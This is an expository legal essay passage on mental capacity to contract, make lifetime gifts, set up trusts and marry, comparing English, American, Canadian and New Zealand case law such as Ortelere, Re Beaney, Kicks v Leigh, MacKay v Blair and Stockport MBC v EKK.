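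The decision interprets rules about litigation, so it does not directly change the test for an ordinary sale or loan. But its reasoning about bad advice is hard to limit to lawsuits. If an adviser tells a confused woman that she is signing a routine form when she is guaranteeing her son's debts, it would be odd to judge her capacity by whether she can understand a routine form.

The Supreme Court left open what happens when an agent makes the contract for a person who lacks capacity. Such a person cannot validly appoint an agent, and Dunhill's side argued that the contract should therefore fail even if the other party did not know of the incapacity. Hale found the authorities "in a state of some confusion" and thought it most unwise to express a view.

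### The American Restatement and Ortelere

Many courts in the United States draw on the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of contract law by the judges, lawyers and scholars of the American Law Institute. The Restatement binds a court only if the court adopts it. Section 15 contains two tests of mental incapacity, which Pennsylvania Fiduciary Litigation's *Capacity to Contract* (2008) calls the cognitive test and the volitional test.

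Under the cognitive test, a contract is voidable if mental illness or defect left a person unable to understand the nature and consequences of the transaction. The volitional test covers a person who may fully understand the transaction but is "unable to act in a reasonable manner" in relation to it. This person can void the contract only if the other party had reason to know of the condition. According to Nolo, most states use the cognitive test and some use the volitional test, which it calls the affective test.

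Unlike English law, the Restatement therefore does not require someone who could not understand the transaction to prove that the other party knew of the incapacity. But if the other party did not know and the terms were fair, the power to undo the contract ends to the extent that performance or changed circumstances would make undoing it inequitable. A court can then adjust the outcome between the two sides. This rule would probably not have helped the buyer in *Archer v Cutler*, because the seller got far less than her land was worth.

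The volitional test became prominent largely through a dispute over a schoolteacher's pension. Grace Ortelere had taught in New York City since 1924. In March 1964 she had a breakdown, and her psychiatrist diagnosed a psychotic depression. She could no longer look after herself, so her husband gave up his job as an electrician to care for her.

In 1958 she had chosen a pension that would pay her husband whatever remained of her retirement reserve if she died early. On 11 February 1965, aged 60 and still under psychiatric treatment, she went to the retirement board and changed her choice. Her new pension would pay the maximum allowance of $450 a month, instead of $375, but nothing after her death. She also borrowed $8,760 from the retirement system, the most it allowed, which left a reserve of $62,165. She died less than two months later, and her husband had no claim to any of the reserve.

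She had understood the choice. Three days before making it, she had written to the board with eight precise questions about her options. New York's traditional test concerned understanding, so her husband was likely to lose, and an intermediate appeal court ruled against him. New York's highest court reversed that ruling in *Ortelere v. Teachers' Retirement Board* (1969). Judge Breitel, writing for the majority, considered the old test a product of nineteenth-century psychology, when people believed that mental illness affected all the faculties at once. The wife's psychiatrist had testified that she could not make a decision of any kind, "small or large", and that patients with her illness could not even decide whether to get out of bed.

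Breitel relied on a draft of what became section 15 and limited the new test. The illness had to be a medically classified psychosis, since otherwise most contracts could be challenged on psychological grounds. The other party had to know or have notice of the illness, and the board knew, or should have known, that Ortelere was on leave for mental illness. Undoing her choice would do little harm to the pension system, whose purpose was to protect teachers and their families. The court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had tried to fit the evidence into the old test when finding for the husband.

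Two judges dissented. Judge Jasen argued that the choice was sensible because husband and wife both had to live on her pension, the extra $75 a month was a 20% increase, and she had no warning that she would soon die. He also thought her letter showed full command of the subject. The letter is less clear evidence than he allowed. Half of its eight questions concerned an option with a beneficiary 27 years younger than she was, so she had been thinking about providing for someone else. She then chose a pension that provided for nobody else, though people also change their minds for ordinary reasons. Jasen's broader objection was that courts cannot reliably distinguish people who are unable to control a choice from people who merely choose badly. This remains the main difficulty with the volitional test.

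Whether a contract can be set aside for insanity can depend on whether the other party knew of it. In December 1928, a man paid $10,000 for a Canadian government annuity, and he died the following July. His widow tried to recover the money on the ground that he had been insane. In *Wilson v. His Majesty the King* (1937), the Exchequer Court of Canada held that the contract was not voidable because the Crown had been unaware of his insanity.

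LexPlug's *Farnum v. Silvano* describes a later American decision that adopted both parts of section 15. The judge required more capacity for a contract than for a will, because a contracting party has to understand the consequences and act reasonably. In England, Ortelere's difficulty would fall most naturally under the part of the statutory test about using or weighing information, whereas the traditional contract rule is about understanding.

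### California Probate Code sections 810 to 812

Sections 810 to 812 of California's Probate Code set out what a person must be able to understand to make contracts and many other decisions, including some about trusts. The legislature added the sections in 1995 and replaced section 812 a year later. *Legal Mental Capacity* (Micheli, 2026) describes sections 810 and 811 in the same terms as the earlier text.

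*CA Prob Code § 810* (Justia, 2024) sets out a presumption that everyone has the capacity to make decisions and to be responsible for them. Under this section, a person with a mental or physical disorder may still be able to contract, marry or make a will. A court should base a finding of incapacity on evidence of a deficit in one or more mental functions "rather than on a diagnosis".

Section 811 lists those functions in four groups, as FindLaw (2023) sets out:

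- alertness and attention, such as knowing the time and place and being able to concentrate;
- information processing, which includes memory, communication, recognising familiar people, understanding quantities, planning and reasoning;
- thought processes, where hallucinations, delusions, severely disorganised thinking or intrusive thoughts may show a deficit;
- the ability to regulate mood, where a deficit may appear as persistent fear, euphoria, hopelessness or apathy out of proportion to the person's circumstances.

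A deficit counts only if it significantly impairs the person's ability to understand and appreciate the consequences of the type of act in question. There must also be evidence connecting the deficit to that act. A woman who no longer recognises her neighbours has a deficit on the list, but that alone would not prove that she could not understand the sale of her car. The court may also consider how frequent, severe and long-lasting her difficulties are.

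Section 812 contains the general standard for making a decision. According to Justia's *CA Prob Code § 812* (2024), the person must be able to communicate the decision and "to understand and appreciate, to the extent relevant", all of the following:

- the rights, duties and responsibilities that the decision creates or affects;
- its probable consequences for the person and, where appropriate, for others;
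- its significant risks and benefits, and the reasonable alternatives.

The section leaves the separate law on wills in place. For contracts, it seems to require more than the English rule, under which a person need only understand the general nature of the agreement. A man who knew he was borrowing money against his house, but could not understand that he might lose it, would have difficulty satisfying California's list. The words "to the extent relevant" keep the list reasonable for small purchases, since a person buying a newspaper has few risks or alternatives to consider.

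The California Court of Appeal applied these sections in *Algo-Heyres v. Oxnard Manor LP* (2023). Cornelio Heyres had a stroke in August 2009 and moved into a nursing home on 3 October. Four days later he signed a five-page agreement to have a private arbitrator, rather than a court, decide any claim he might have against the home. He lived there until he died nine years later. His family then sued for neglect and wrongful death, and the home tried to enforce the agreement.

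Hospital staff had rated Heyres's comprehension, memory and problem-solving at 1 on a seven-point scale. He could follow a one-step instruction but not a two-step one. His son said he did not appear to recognise his wife. The home relied on a nurse's note from the day of signing, with boxes ticked for "alert" and "oriented", and on doctors' forms with a box ticked for capacity. The trial judge gave these forms little weight because nobody had explained the basis for them. The appeal court upheld the judge's finding that Heyres could not understand and appreciate what he was giving up, so the agreement was unenforceable.

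The court required the nursing home to prove that a valid agreement existed, and without capacity there was no valid consent. It did not ask whether the home knew of his incapacity. An English court would have considered what the home knew, but might well have reached the same result, because staff who discussed his care with his son instead of with him would have had trouble claiming they didn't know. The difference between the two approaches would matter more if the other party were a stranger.

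Under Californian law, such contracts may be subject to rescission, meaning that they can be undone, rather than void. According to an official summary of the 1995 bill circulated by Mayberg, a state official, this applies to contracts made by a person of unsound mind who is "not entirely without understanding" before a court has determined that the person lacks capacity.

### Who should bear the loss

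Critics of *Hart v O'Connor* object that it leaves people unprotected when they are least able to protect themselves. The best example is the seller in *Archer v Cutler*, who sold her land for at least $7,000 less than it was worth and would have had no remedy under the rule in *Hart*.

Lord Brightman answered that a sane seller would have had no remedy either. But a sane seller can get a valuation, hold out for more or refuse to sell, and the law holds her to a bad price partly because she had those choices. The seller with dementia could not make real use of them, so it does not seem illogical to release her from a bargain that would bind somebody else.

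McKendrick points out that the rule may also tempt judges to stretch the facts. In *Ayres v Hazelgrove* (1984), Lady Ayres, who had senile dementia, sold paintings for a fraction of their value to a man who visited her at home when she was alone. He denied knowing about her condition, but the judge inferred that he must have known and set the sales aside. The inference may well have been correct, but judges have a reason to infer knowledge when they can't help the victim without it.

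The law protects children much more strongly than adults who lack capacity. An adult who contracts with a 17-year-old generally cannot enforce the contract by proving that he thought she was 18. In *R Leslie Ltd v Sheill* (1914), a child lied about his age to borrow £400, and the moneylenders could not recover it. One possible reason for the difference is that it is far easier to find out whether someone is a child than whether they have lost capacity. The legal scholar Peter Birks suggested another reason, which is that adults, especially very old ones, need other people to be willing to deal with them. If any sale by an 85-year-old could later be cancelled, buyers would avoid her or insist on supervision, and she would lose much of her independence. Children need this willingness less, because adults do not generally expect to contract with them on equal terms.

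McKendrick doubts that this justifies the rule in *Hart*. He argues that if the law does not protect elderly people from bad bargains, their children may obtain powers of attorney and take over their finances, which is also a loss of independence. He suggests that incapacity alone might be enough for a person to recover what they handed over, whatever the other party knew. Scots law already takes that approach, so experience in Scotland would be a good test of Birks's prediction that buyers would become wary of elderly sellers.

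A drawback of the Scottish approach is that an innocent buyer who paid the full price can lose the property. Birks suggested an intermediate rule that would let a person recover property if the other party knew of the incapacity or had obtained the property for less than it was worth. This seems the better balance. An honest buyer who paid a proper price could rely on the contract, and one who paid too little would lose only a bargain he had no particular right to expect, provided he got his money back. Birks's rule would have released the seller in *Archer v Cutler*. O'Connor's family would still have had to show that the independent valuer had set the price of the farmland too low.

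## Capacity to make a lifetime gift or a trust

A person who makes a gift gets nothing in return, unlike someone who makes a bad contract. The recipient has paid nothing, which is probably why the judges in the English cases below considered only what the giver could understand, and not whether the recipient knew of any incapacity.

How much the giver must understand depends mainly on how much of their property they are giving away. A trust, which gives a trustee control of property for the benefit of other people, is harder to classify because it can take effect during the owner's life, at death, or partly at each.

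### Re Beaney

The leading English case on lifetime gifts is *Re Beaney* (1978). Mrs Beaney was an elderly widow with three children, and her house was her only significant asset. Her mental condition had been getting worse for three years. According to LexisPSL's *Challenging lifetime dispositions* (2018), she gave the house to her eldest daughter shortly after going into hospital with dementia, and died a year later without a will. The Court of Appeal of New Zealand's *Mackay v Blair* (2026) adds that a solicitor told her the document would give her house to that daughter. She signed, and the witnesses thought she knew what she was doing. If the transfer was valid, her other two children would inherit almost nothing.

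The judge, Martin Nourse, held that she had to be able to understand three things:

- she was giving away her only valuable asset and would no longer own it;
- she was deciding in advance who would get her property, and so leaving almost nothing to pass on her death;
- she was preferring one child and cutting out the other two completely.

A professor of neurology and a psychiatrist gave evidence that her dementia was very advanced and that she could not have had a lucid interval. The High Court of Justice noted in *Kicks* that she could not even understand that she was making an absolute gift. Nourse held that the transfer was void.

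He began with the principle in *Gibbons v Wright* that capacity depends on the particular transaction, and turned it into a sliding scale on which more complex or important acts require more understanding. In his view a will always requires a high degree of understanding, but the degree required for a contract or a lifetime gift varies. If a gift is trivial compared with the giver's other assets, a low degree is enough. If it disposes of the giver's only valuable asset, the giver needs as much understanding as for a will, including an understanding of the extent of the property and the claims of everyone who might have hoped to receive it.

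Nourse put such a gift at the upper end of the scale because it pre-empts the will. A woman who gives away her house can still make a will, but she has little left to leave in it. If the gift required less understanding than a will, relatives of someone who could no longer make a valid will could get the same result by asking for a transfer of the property instead.

A lifetime gift arguably should require more capacity than a will. A will takes nothing from the testator while she is alive, and she can revoke it. A gift of a house takes away her home, or the money that would have paid for her care, at once and usually for good. Nourse's first requirement, that she understand she would lose the house, partly reflects this difference. Later judges have asked more directly whether the giver could understand what the gift would do to her own life.

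The test is one of ability, as in *Gibbons v Wright*, so it is awkward that Nourse also relied on the fact that nobody had explained the other children's claims or the extent of the property to Mrs Beaney. A capable person might sign without hearing these explained, so the missing explanation cannot prove incapacity by itself. Relying on it makes more sense alongside the medical evidence. Mrs Beaney could not have worked out the consequences for herself, and a longer explanation would hardly have helped, because she could not follow even the solicitor's short one.

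### Three gifts from one donor

Suppose a widow's only assets are a house worth £250,000 and savings of £50,000. Her will divides everything equally between her three children. Over several years she gives £200 to a neighbour, £20,000 to her son and finally the house to her elder daughter.

| Gift | Share of the original £300,000 | What she must be able to understand |
|---|---|---|
| £200 to the neighbour | Less than 0.1% | The neighbour will keep the money and she will not get it back |
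| £20,000 to her son | About 7% | The money is a gift and not a loan, and it will use up about two-fifths of her savings; perhaps also that her other children are getting nothing similar |
| The house to her daughter | About 83% | She will no longer own her home and may have no right to stay in it; it is most of what she has; her other children will inherit very little; she will have only about £30,000 to live on |

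*Re Beaney* settles how much understanding the first gift requires. It almost settles the third, but Nourse wrote of a giver's "only asset of value" and this widow would still have some savings. In *Sutton v Sutton* (2009), a father had transferred his house to his son. Although the house was his main asset but not his only one, the judge still required a high degree of understanding, including an understanding of the claims of others who might have received the house. The judge declared the transfer invalid, but both the son and the person administering the father's estate had asked him to, so the case is a weaker precedent than a contested one would be.

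The gift of £20,000 is the difficult case. The widow must at least understand that she is giving the money away, and it seems reasonable to expect her to understand how the gift affects her savings. *Re Beaney* does not say whether she must also compare her son's needs with her daughters'. It sets the requirement at the two ends of the scale and says only that, between them, the requirement varies with the circumstances.

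A more recent case concerned a gift in the middle of the scale. In September 2015 Roland Blythe, aged 82, transferred £200,000 to his daughter Corinne so that she could buy her council home. His will left his estate equally to her, her sister Stephanie and their brother. After his death Stephanie argued that he had lacked the capacity to make the gift, and that it had disposed of most of his assets. In *Corinne Blythe v Stephanie Blythe* (2023), the High Court of Justice found that the gift was about 45% of his total assets and two-thirds of his liquid ones, and held that he had needed less understanding to make it than to make a will.

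The judge, Master McQuail, based that answer on Roland's circumstances as well as the percentage. Roland appeared to have had the £200,000 invested for the previous two years without needing it, and on the day of the gift he put another £45,000 into a savings account for "safe keeping". His remaining assets were still substantial, so the gift made the children's shares unequal but did not deprive the other two of virtually all their inheritance. A gift of the same amount might have required more understanding from a man who needed the money to pay for a nursing home.

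A psychiatrist had diagnosed Roland with moderate dementia in 2013. His score on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a 30-point screening test, rose from 16 to 23 after he began medication. He had an old friend inspect the property before the purchase and met a bank official alone to arrange the payment. Two months after the gift, a psychiatrist found signs of advanced dementia. The judge upheld the gift because she was not satisfied that he had been incapable of understanding it in September.

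She also noted that English law has not settled whether a gift by someone without capacity is void, as in *Re Beaney*, or only voidable. The difference can matter because the giver's executor may lose the right to undo a voidable gift by treating it as valid or waiting too long. Stephanie was the executor, and her solicitor had described the payment as a gift on the inheritance tax forms. The judge did not have to resolve the question because the gift was valid anyway.

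### A series of gifts

A scale based on the size of each gift would be easy to evade. If the widow gave her daughter £20,000 a month, no single payment would be very large, but she would give away £240,000 in a year. Someone who wanted her money, and knew that she could not understand the loss of it all, could ask for it in instalments instead.

Ryan-Morgan and Troup's *Capacity to Make a Lifetime Gift* states the rule that prevents this. If somebody makes a series of gifts over a relatively short period, a court should apply the *Beaney* test to the course of conduct as a whole instead of to each gift. The widow would need to be able to understand that she was giving away most of her property, even if she could understand each payment separately. The High Court of Australia reasoned similarly about the Gibbons sisters, who had to be able to understand the scheme their documents carried out.

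Lily Morris's last years show how quickly such transactions can accumulate. Morris was a retired nursing sister in Derbyshire whose husband died in December 1995. About four years earlier, she had advertised for someone to sew and iron, and met Pauline Rushin. In February 1996 Morris signed an agreement to transfer her farmhouse to Rushin for £50. The agreement allowed Morris to live there for the rest of her life and required Rushin to care for her. The High Court of Justice's *The Special Trustees for Great Ormond Street and Another v Pauline Rushin* (2000) records that the house was worth between £200,000 and £300,000.

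Other substantial gifts and loans followed, and Rushin or her daughter became a signatory on a bank account, according to a summary of *The Special Trustees of Great Ormond Street Hospital for Children v Rushin*. In March 1996 Mrs Morris made a new will leaving what remained of her estate to the hospital and the National Trust. By the time she died in April 1997, her carers had received much of what those charities might have inherited. The court presumed undue influence because she was vulnerable and dealing with her carer.

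The phrase "relatively short period" is vague. The claim in *Gary Alexander MacDougall v Lloyd Philip Thomas & Ors* challenges substantial gifts and other transactions made between 2005 and 2020. Fifteen years seems too long to treat as one course of conduct unless a common plan connects the gifts, since a person may give generously every Christmas without ever deciding to give away a large sum overall.

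When the widow gives her son £20,000, she may not know that she will later give away the house. It would be strange if the second gift invalidated the first by raising the standard for it afterwards. If there was no plan, it would be fairer to judge each gift in light of those already made. When she signs away the house, she should be able to understand that much of her savings has gone too. If a relative had planned all the gifts from the start, a court would have better reason to judge them together.

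Other people carried out some of the transactions in the MacDougall claim using a power of attorney. If a person can no longer make a gift, an attorney, or a deputy appointed by the Court of Protection, may make one for them, but Ryan-Morgan and Troup describe that power as strictly limited. A family therefore cannot avoid the *Beaney* test simply by having the attorney give the house away.

### Kicks v Leigh

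Joyce Smith's disputed gift of £292,899.92 was near the top of the scale. On Christmas Eve 2009, Mrs Smith told her doctor that she wanted to stay in her home near Oxford. Three days later her daughter, Georgina Leigh, and her son-in-law took her to their home in Kent, and he changed the locks on her house the same day. By mid-January she was in a care home, and her house went on the market that month. The Leighs managed nearly all of the sale, and Mrs Smith authorised the solicitors by telephone to pay them the proceeds.

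Mrs Smith's last will, made in 2008, already favoured Mrs Leigh and her children but also left something to the two grandchildren who brought the case. The gift removed most of what they stood to inherit and left Mrs Smith with little to pay for her care. The judge inferred that the house was Mrs Smith's main asset, partly because Mrs Leigh had refused to disclose financial papers. He applied *Re Beaney* rather than the statutory test, so Mrs Smith had to be able to understand the extent of the property, the claims of everyone who might have received it, and the effect of the gift on her own life.

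The grandchildren failed to prove that Mrs Smith lacked the capacity to make the gift, even though the court had barred Mrs Leigh from presenting evidence because she had ignored its orders. Mrs Smith had scored 23 on the Mini-Mental State Examination in November 2009. She did badly on a separate test of short-term memory, but nobody with the right expertise explained what that score meant for her ability to understand a gift. A hospital doctor suspected cognitive impairment caused by poor blood supply to the brain, but did not say how severe it was. The grandchildren had permission to obtain an expert report but put it off because they expected to win on undue influence.

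Friends and relatives described Mrs Smith as forgetful and "doddery", but most of them thought she knew her own mind. The judge gave more weight to the evidence of a solicitor who had visited her in November about a power of attorney and had no concerns about her capacity. Because the visit concerned control of her money, it was useful evidence of whether she could understand a gift of nearly everything she had. Evidence that she could decide where to live would have been less useful.

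There was no evidence that anyone had explained the gift to Mrs Smith, or that she had thought about its effect on her will or her care. In August 2010 she told a visitor that she did not know where her money was. The judge considered all this relevant only to what she had actually understood, and held that incapacity had not been proved.

He still set the gift aside for undue influence. Mrs Smith was frightened of upsetting Mrs Leigh, her only surviving daughter. In November, after independent advice, she had decided against giving Mrs Leigh sole control of her affairs, but she then signed two papers in Mrs Leigh's handwriting that reversed the decision. The judge found that Mrs Leigh had gained ascendancy over her mother, that such a large gift needed an explanation, and that nobody had given one. He ruled that Mrs Leigh must pay the full sum into the estate with interest.

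A capacity test would have dealt poorly with what went wrong here. Mrs Smith might well have understood the gift if an independent solicitor had explained it to her, but no one did. The judge could protect her estate without finding that she lacked capacity.

### MacKay v Blair

In 2026 the New Zealand Court of Appeal considered a gift tied to plans for the giver's future home and care. Takoto MacKay was born in 1948 and left school at 14 without learning to read and write properly. Her husband, who had managed their finances, died in April 2017 and left her with assets of about $940,000. She was grieving and depressed, and came to depend on her daughter, Mere Blair. The two visited houses where all three generations could live together.

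Ms Blair bought one in November 2017, in her own name, for $636,000. Mrs MacKay paid $346,000 towards it, of which Ms Blair treated $10,000 as a loan. Mrs MacKay had signed a letter describing the whole sum as a gift. A mortgage broker supplied the wording to satisfy the bank. Mrs MacKay's doctor wrote that she was "of sound mind", and a solicitor advised her to get independent legal advice, but she declined her daughter's offer to arrange it. The two women fell out in 2019, and Mrs MacKay asked for her money back.

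At trial, two psychiatrists agreed that in 2017 she had a depressive disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder and an intellectual disability, but not dementia. They disagreed about her capacity. Dr Lim thought she would have had great difficulty understanding the implications of a large financial transaction, even with independent advice. Dr Casey, who had not met her, thought she probably could have understood the gift.

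The trial judge preferred Dr Casey's opinion and upheld the gift. He observed that a payment of about a third of Mrs MacKay's estate would lie between the two ends of the *Beaney* scale, so it would require nearly as much understanding as a will. He found that she knew the difference between a gift and a loan, and understood how the payment would affect her other children.

The Court of Appeal of New Zealand thought he had examined too narrow a transaction. In its view, Mrs MacKay had advanced the money as part of an arrangement under which she expected to live in the house for the rest of her life and have her daughter look after her, rather than simply choosing between a gift and a loan. Her capacity therefore depended on whether she could understand that, if they fell out, she would have no right to live in the house, no right to a refund and no way of requiring her daughter to care for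 her. The court found no evidence that she could evaluate the other ways of owning the property, such as buying it jointly.

The court also criticised the judge for disregarding a report by a psychologist, Ms Andrews, because it was not an affidavit. Ms Andrews had found that Mrs MacKay had the reading age of a seven-year-old and struggled to add two-digit numbers. Both psychiatrists had accepted her finding of an intellectual disability.

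The court found enough evidence to support an argument that Mrs MacKay lacked capacity, and said that the judge should have required Ms Blair to prove that her mother had it. It set aside his judgment and sent the case back to the High Court for a rehearing. But it did not find that Mrs MacKay lacked capacity, or say how much understanding a gift of one-third of a person's estate requires.

The court was right to look at the whole arrangement. A cash gift is one of the simplest transactions, but this one committed a woman's savings to a home she would not own. The UK Supreme Court had used similar reasoning in *Dunhill v Burgin*, when it considered the claim Ms Dunhill actually had instead of the small one her lawyers presented. *MacKay* also shows that the share of a person's wealth being given away is an incomplete measure of how much they need to understand. A third of an estate given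 outright to a child who needs a deposit is easier to understand than the same sum given in the hope of lifelong care.

The court's reasoning is less convincing where it moves from what Mrs MacKay understood to what she was able to understand. It relies partly on the fact that nobody discussed joint ownership with her or told her what would happen if the relationship failed. In *Kicks* the judge treated gaps of that kind as irrelevant to capacity, because a capable person can also be badly informed. Dr Lim's opinion that advice would not have solved the problem and the results of Ms Andrews's tests were better evidence of inability, and they were good reasons for a rehearing. The lack of discussion fits better with Mrs MacKay's other arguments, that she had never intended an outright gift and that Ms Blair had unduly influenced her.

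### Andersen v Hunt and Lintz v Lintz

A trust can serve the same purpose as a will. The owner puts property into it, keeps control while alive, and names the people who will receive it at death. Another trust may resemble a contract, with continuing duties, tax arrangements and rules about who gets the income. California sets the threshold for making a will in section 6100.5 of the Probate Code, and the general threshold for contracts and other decisions in sections 810 to 812. Courts have had to decide which threshold applies to a trust.

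Wayne Andersen and his wife set up a family trust in 1992 for their two children. She died the next year. In 2003, after a stroke, he amended the trust to leave 60% of his estate to Pauline Hunt, his long-term partner, and to divide the rest equally among his children and a grandson. He made two more amendments, one of which removed the grandson. After his death in 2006, the children challenged all three amendments. The probate court applied the general threshold and found that he had lacked capacity.

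The California Court of Appeal's *Andersen v. Hunt* (2011) reversed that ruling on the amendments. Section 6100.5 mentions only wills, as the children had argued, but the court reasoned that the standard in sections 810 to 812 varies with the act. Those sections refer to a person's ability to understand the consequences of the particular decision, and more complicated decisions appear to need more mental ability. Andersen's amendments did little more than state what percentage each person would get. The court saw no difference between them and a will, so it applied the standard for wills and found no substantial evidence that he had failed to meet it.

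The same court upheld the finding that Andersen had lacked the capacity to move money into accounts he held jointly with Hunt and to change the beneficiary of his life insurance. The joint account ruling is understandable, because a joint owner may be able to use the money straight away. The insurance ruling is harder to explain, because naming the person who will receive a payment on one's death seems at least as simple as dividing a trust into percentages, and it has much the same effect as a will. The court's reasons on this point are in the unpublished part of its opinion.

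Robert Lintz's trusts were much more complicated. He was a retired property developer worth millions of dollars, with three children from earlier marriages. In 2005 he remarried Lois Lintz, about five years after their divorce. Over the next three years, amendments gave her a growing share of his estate and disinherited his two eldest children. In June 2008 the couple signed a new joint trust that purported to turn all his property into community property, which spouses own together. The trust gave her the use of his estate for life and the power to disinherit his youngest child and leave whatever remained to her own children.

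The probate court applied the threshold for wills and found that Lintz had capacity. In *Lintz v. Lintz* (2014), the California Court of Appeal held that this was the wrong standard. It accepted the reasoning in *Andersen*, but considered Lintz's trust documents "unquestionably more complex" than a will. They dealt with community property, provided income for the surviving spouse, and created several further trusts on a death, one of them with estate tax in mind. His capacity to sign them therefore depended on sections 810 to 812.

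The mistake about capacity did not change the result. The probate court had already found that Lintz's wife obtained the later documents by undue influence, and the appeal court affirmed the judgment on that ground. No court decided whether Lintz could have met the higher standard.

These decisions reverse the English ranking. In *Re Beaney* the standard for a will is the highest on the scale, but in *Lintz* it is "significantly lower" than the standard for a complex trust. The rankings compare wills with different things, however, since California's general standard demands more than the English test for contracts. The standard also rises with the complexity of the document in California, but with the size of the owner's loss in England. A Californian who leaves an entire fortune to one person in a single sentence may therefore need only the capacity to make a will, while someone in England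 needs a high degree of understanding to give away a house by a short deed.

### Effect and label

In *Re Beaney*, *Andersen* and *Lintz*, the judges classified a document by its effect and gave little weight to its name. The main argument for doing so is that the person who drafts a document chooses its name. If the name decided the threshold, a lawyer could make a transaction easier to uphold by calling it a sale instead of a gift. Lily Morris's agreement was a sale in form, and as an ordinary contract it would have required her only to understand its general nature. But its effect was to dispose of a house worth over £200,000 for £50 and a promise of care.

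But an effect can be hard to classify too. The promise of care had some value, and if Mrs Morris had lived for another twenty years and needed daily nursing, the agreement might have been a reasonable bargain. On the day she signed, it was partly a purchase and partly a gift, and nobody could know in what proportions. Mrs MacKay's payment was also partly a purchase and partly a gift.

Trusts create similar difficulties. Andersen's original trust ran to 16 pages, and his children complained that it was full of ambiguities, but the court considered only the short amendments. That is sensible if the rest of the trust is unaffected, but less so if a change from 40% to 60% triggers tax or property consequences under the original terms. A person could then understand the new percentages without knowing what the change would do.

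Whether the owner can reverse the transaction is some guide to how strict the standard should be. In *Walton v. Bank of California* (1963), a California court applied a stricter standard to an irrevocable trust that took effect during the owner's lifetime. Such a trust is much like a gift of a house. If the owner can revoke the trust, a mistaken choice does less harm, at least while the owner is well enough to notice the mistake and revoke it.

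Even before *Lintz*, the State Bar of California (2013) described the law as uncertain for trusts, amendments and other transfers that work like wills, because section 812 neither includes nor excludes them. *Andersen* applied the standard for wills to a change of percentages, and *Lintz* applied the general standard to a set of trusts with tax and property provisions. It remains unclear which standard applies to a trust of intermediate complexity, such as one that holds a grandchild's share until she is 25.

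A judge can therefore classify a transaction by its effect, adding up the assets and studying the documents after the event. Even then the information may be incomplete, as when Master McQuail had to estimate Roland Blythe's wealth in 2015 from what he owned at his death two years later. Classification is much harder for a bank clerk who sees a £20,000 payment and doesn't know whether the customer has £50,000 or £5 million. A lawyer can ask about the client's other property and recent gifts and, if the classification is still in doubt, check that the client meets the stricter standard. But a lawyer who does this may turn away clients who could have met the right standard but not the stricter one.

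## Capacity to marry

The widow with a house worth £250,000 and savings of £50,000 needs a high degree of understanding to give the house away, but far less to get married. In England and Wales, marriage automatically revokes her existing will, unless she made it in expectation of that marriage. If she then dies without making another, the intestacy rules give her new husband her belongings, a fixed sum (set at £322,000 in July 2023) and half of the rest. Her estate is smaller than the fixed sum, so he would inherit all of it and her three children nothing.

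English judges have kept the threshold for marriage low since the nineteenth century. They regard marriage as easy to understand, and a high threshold would stop many disabled people from marrying. They have disagreed about exactly what a person must understand, and the newest version of the test dates from July 2026.

### Durham, Park and Sheffield

In *Durham v Durham* (1885), the Earl of Durham sought an annulment, arguing that his wife had been insane when they married. Sir James Hannen, the judge in *Parker v Felgate*, refused. He called the marriage contract "a very simple one which does not require a high degree of intelligence", and described it as an agreement between a man and a woman to live together and love one another, to the exclusion of everybody else. Mostyn noted in *NB v MI* (2021) that this description became the universal standard.

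The Australian judges in *Gibbons v Wright* took their remark about soundness of mind "in the air" from an English case, *Estate of Park* (1954). Robert Park, an elderly man in poor health, married and made a will on the same day. The will failed because he lacked testamentary capacity, but the Court of Appeal upheld the marriage, which it held to require less capacity. Since the marriage had revoked any earlier will and the new one was invalid, Park died intestate.

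The modern cases start with *Sheffield City Council v E* (2004). The council believed that E, a 21-year-old woman, functioned at the level of a 13-year-old, and it wanted to stop her from marrying a 37-year-old man with a history of violent sexual offences. Mr Justice Munby had to settle in advance which questions the experts should answer about E, as Mental Health Law Online explains. He did not decide whether she could marry.

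Munby held that, beyond the words of the ceremony, a person must be able to understand the nature of the marriage contract, and therefore the duties and responsibilities that normally attach to marriage. In his summary, the couple agree to live together and love one another, and take on mutual obligations that typically include sharing a home and a domestic life. He insisted that this was still a simple contract, which anyone of normal intelligence could readily understand. But he had expanded Hannen's single sentence into a list, and later judges disagreed about what belonged on it.

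### Marriage in general or one particular spouse

Munby also decided that E needed only the capacity to marry, rather than the capacity to marry this particular man. He wrote that one suitor may be "a loving pauper" and another "a wife-beating millionaire", but the contract and its legal consequences are the same with either. *Sheffield City Council v E; Re E (An Alleged Patient)* quotes his conclusion that the court had no jurisdiction to consider whether marrying the man was in E's best interests.

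The question arose again in *Stockport MBC v EKK* in November 2025. EKK, a woman in her eighties with vascular dementia, had wanted for some time to marry her partner, ID, who was about 20 years younger. The council suspected him of mismanaging her money, though no court had made findings against him. The couple had booked the register office, but the wedding did not go ahead because the council became involved. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Court of Protection considers correct legal test*, an expert assessed EKK's capacity for eight kinds of decision. He thought she could decide whether to marry and whether to have sexual relations, but not where to live, how to manage her money or whom to have contact with.

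The council's barrister argued that it was nonsense to consider marriage in the abstract when EKK planned to marry a particular man, ID. Mr Justice Trowell thought this a strong argument but rejected it, partly because he considered himself bound by the Court of Appeal's 2013 decision in *York City Council v C*. He also reasoned that if EKK had to be able to assess ID, the court would first have to decide what was relevant about him, which nobody does for an ordinary bride. The barrister had already offered five pieces of information about ID, all unfavourable. New Law Journal's *Court draws line on marriage capacity test* (2026) calls what the judge wanted to avoid "spouse vetting".

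Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity to marry* criticises both parts of this reasoning. The *York* case concerned a woman's capacity to live with her husband, so its remarks about marriage may not have bound Trowell. The Supreme Court had since held, in a case about sexual relations, that courts should define a decision by its concrete circumstances where these matter. And if EKK could not make decisions about contact, other people would make them for her and could keep her away from the register office, so they would in effect still be vetting ID.

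EKK's capacity to marry seems of little use to her if somebody else may decide whether she can meet the groom. In *MacKay v Blair*, the New Zealand court refused to treat a payment to a daughter as a gift in the abstract, because its risks depended on the arrangement between the two women. The risks of marriage depend even more on the other person. Trowell answers that a judge who investigates a fiancé will be tempted to decide whether the marriage is wise, and the council's one-sided list suggests that he was right to worry.

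Parliament has provided another way to take the particular spouse into account. A court can make a forced marriage protection order even for an adult who has the capacity to marry and says they want to. Mental Capacity Law and Policy calls such an order a "rare statutory beast" because it can restrain people who have capacity in order to protect them.

### NB v MI

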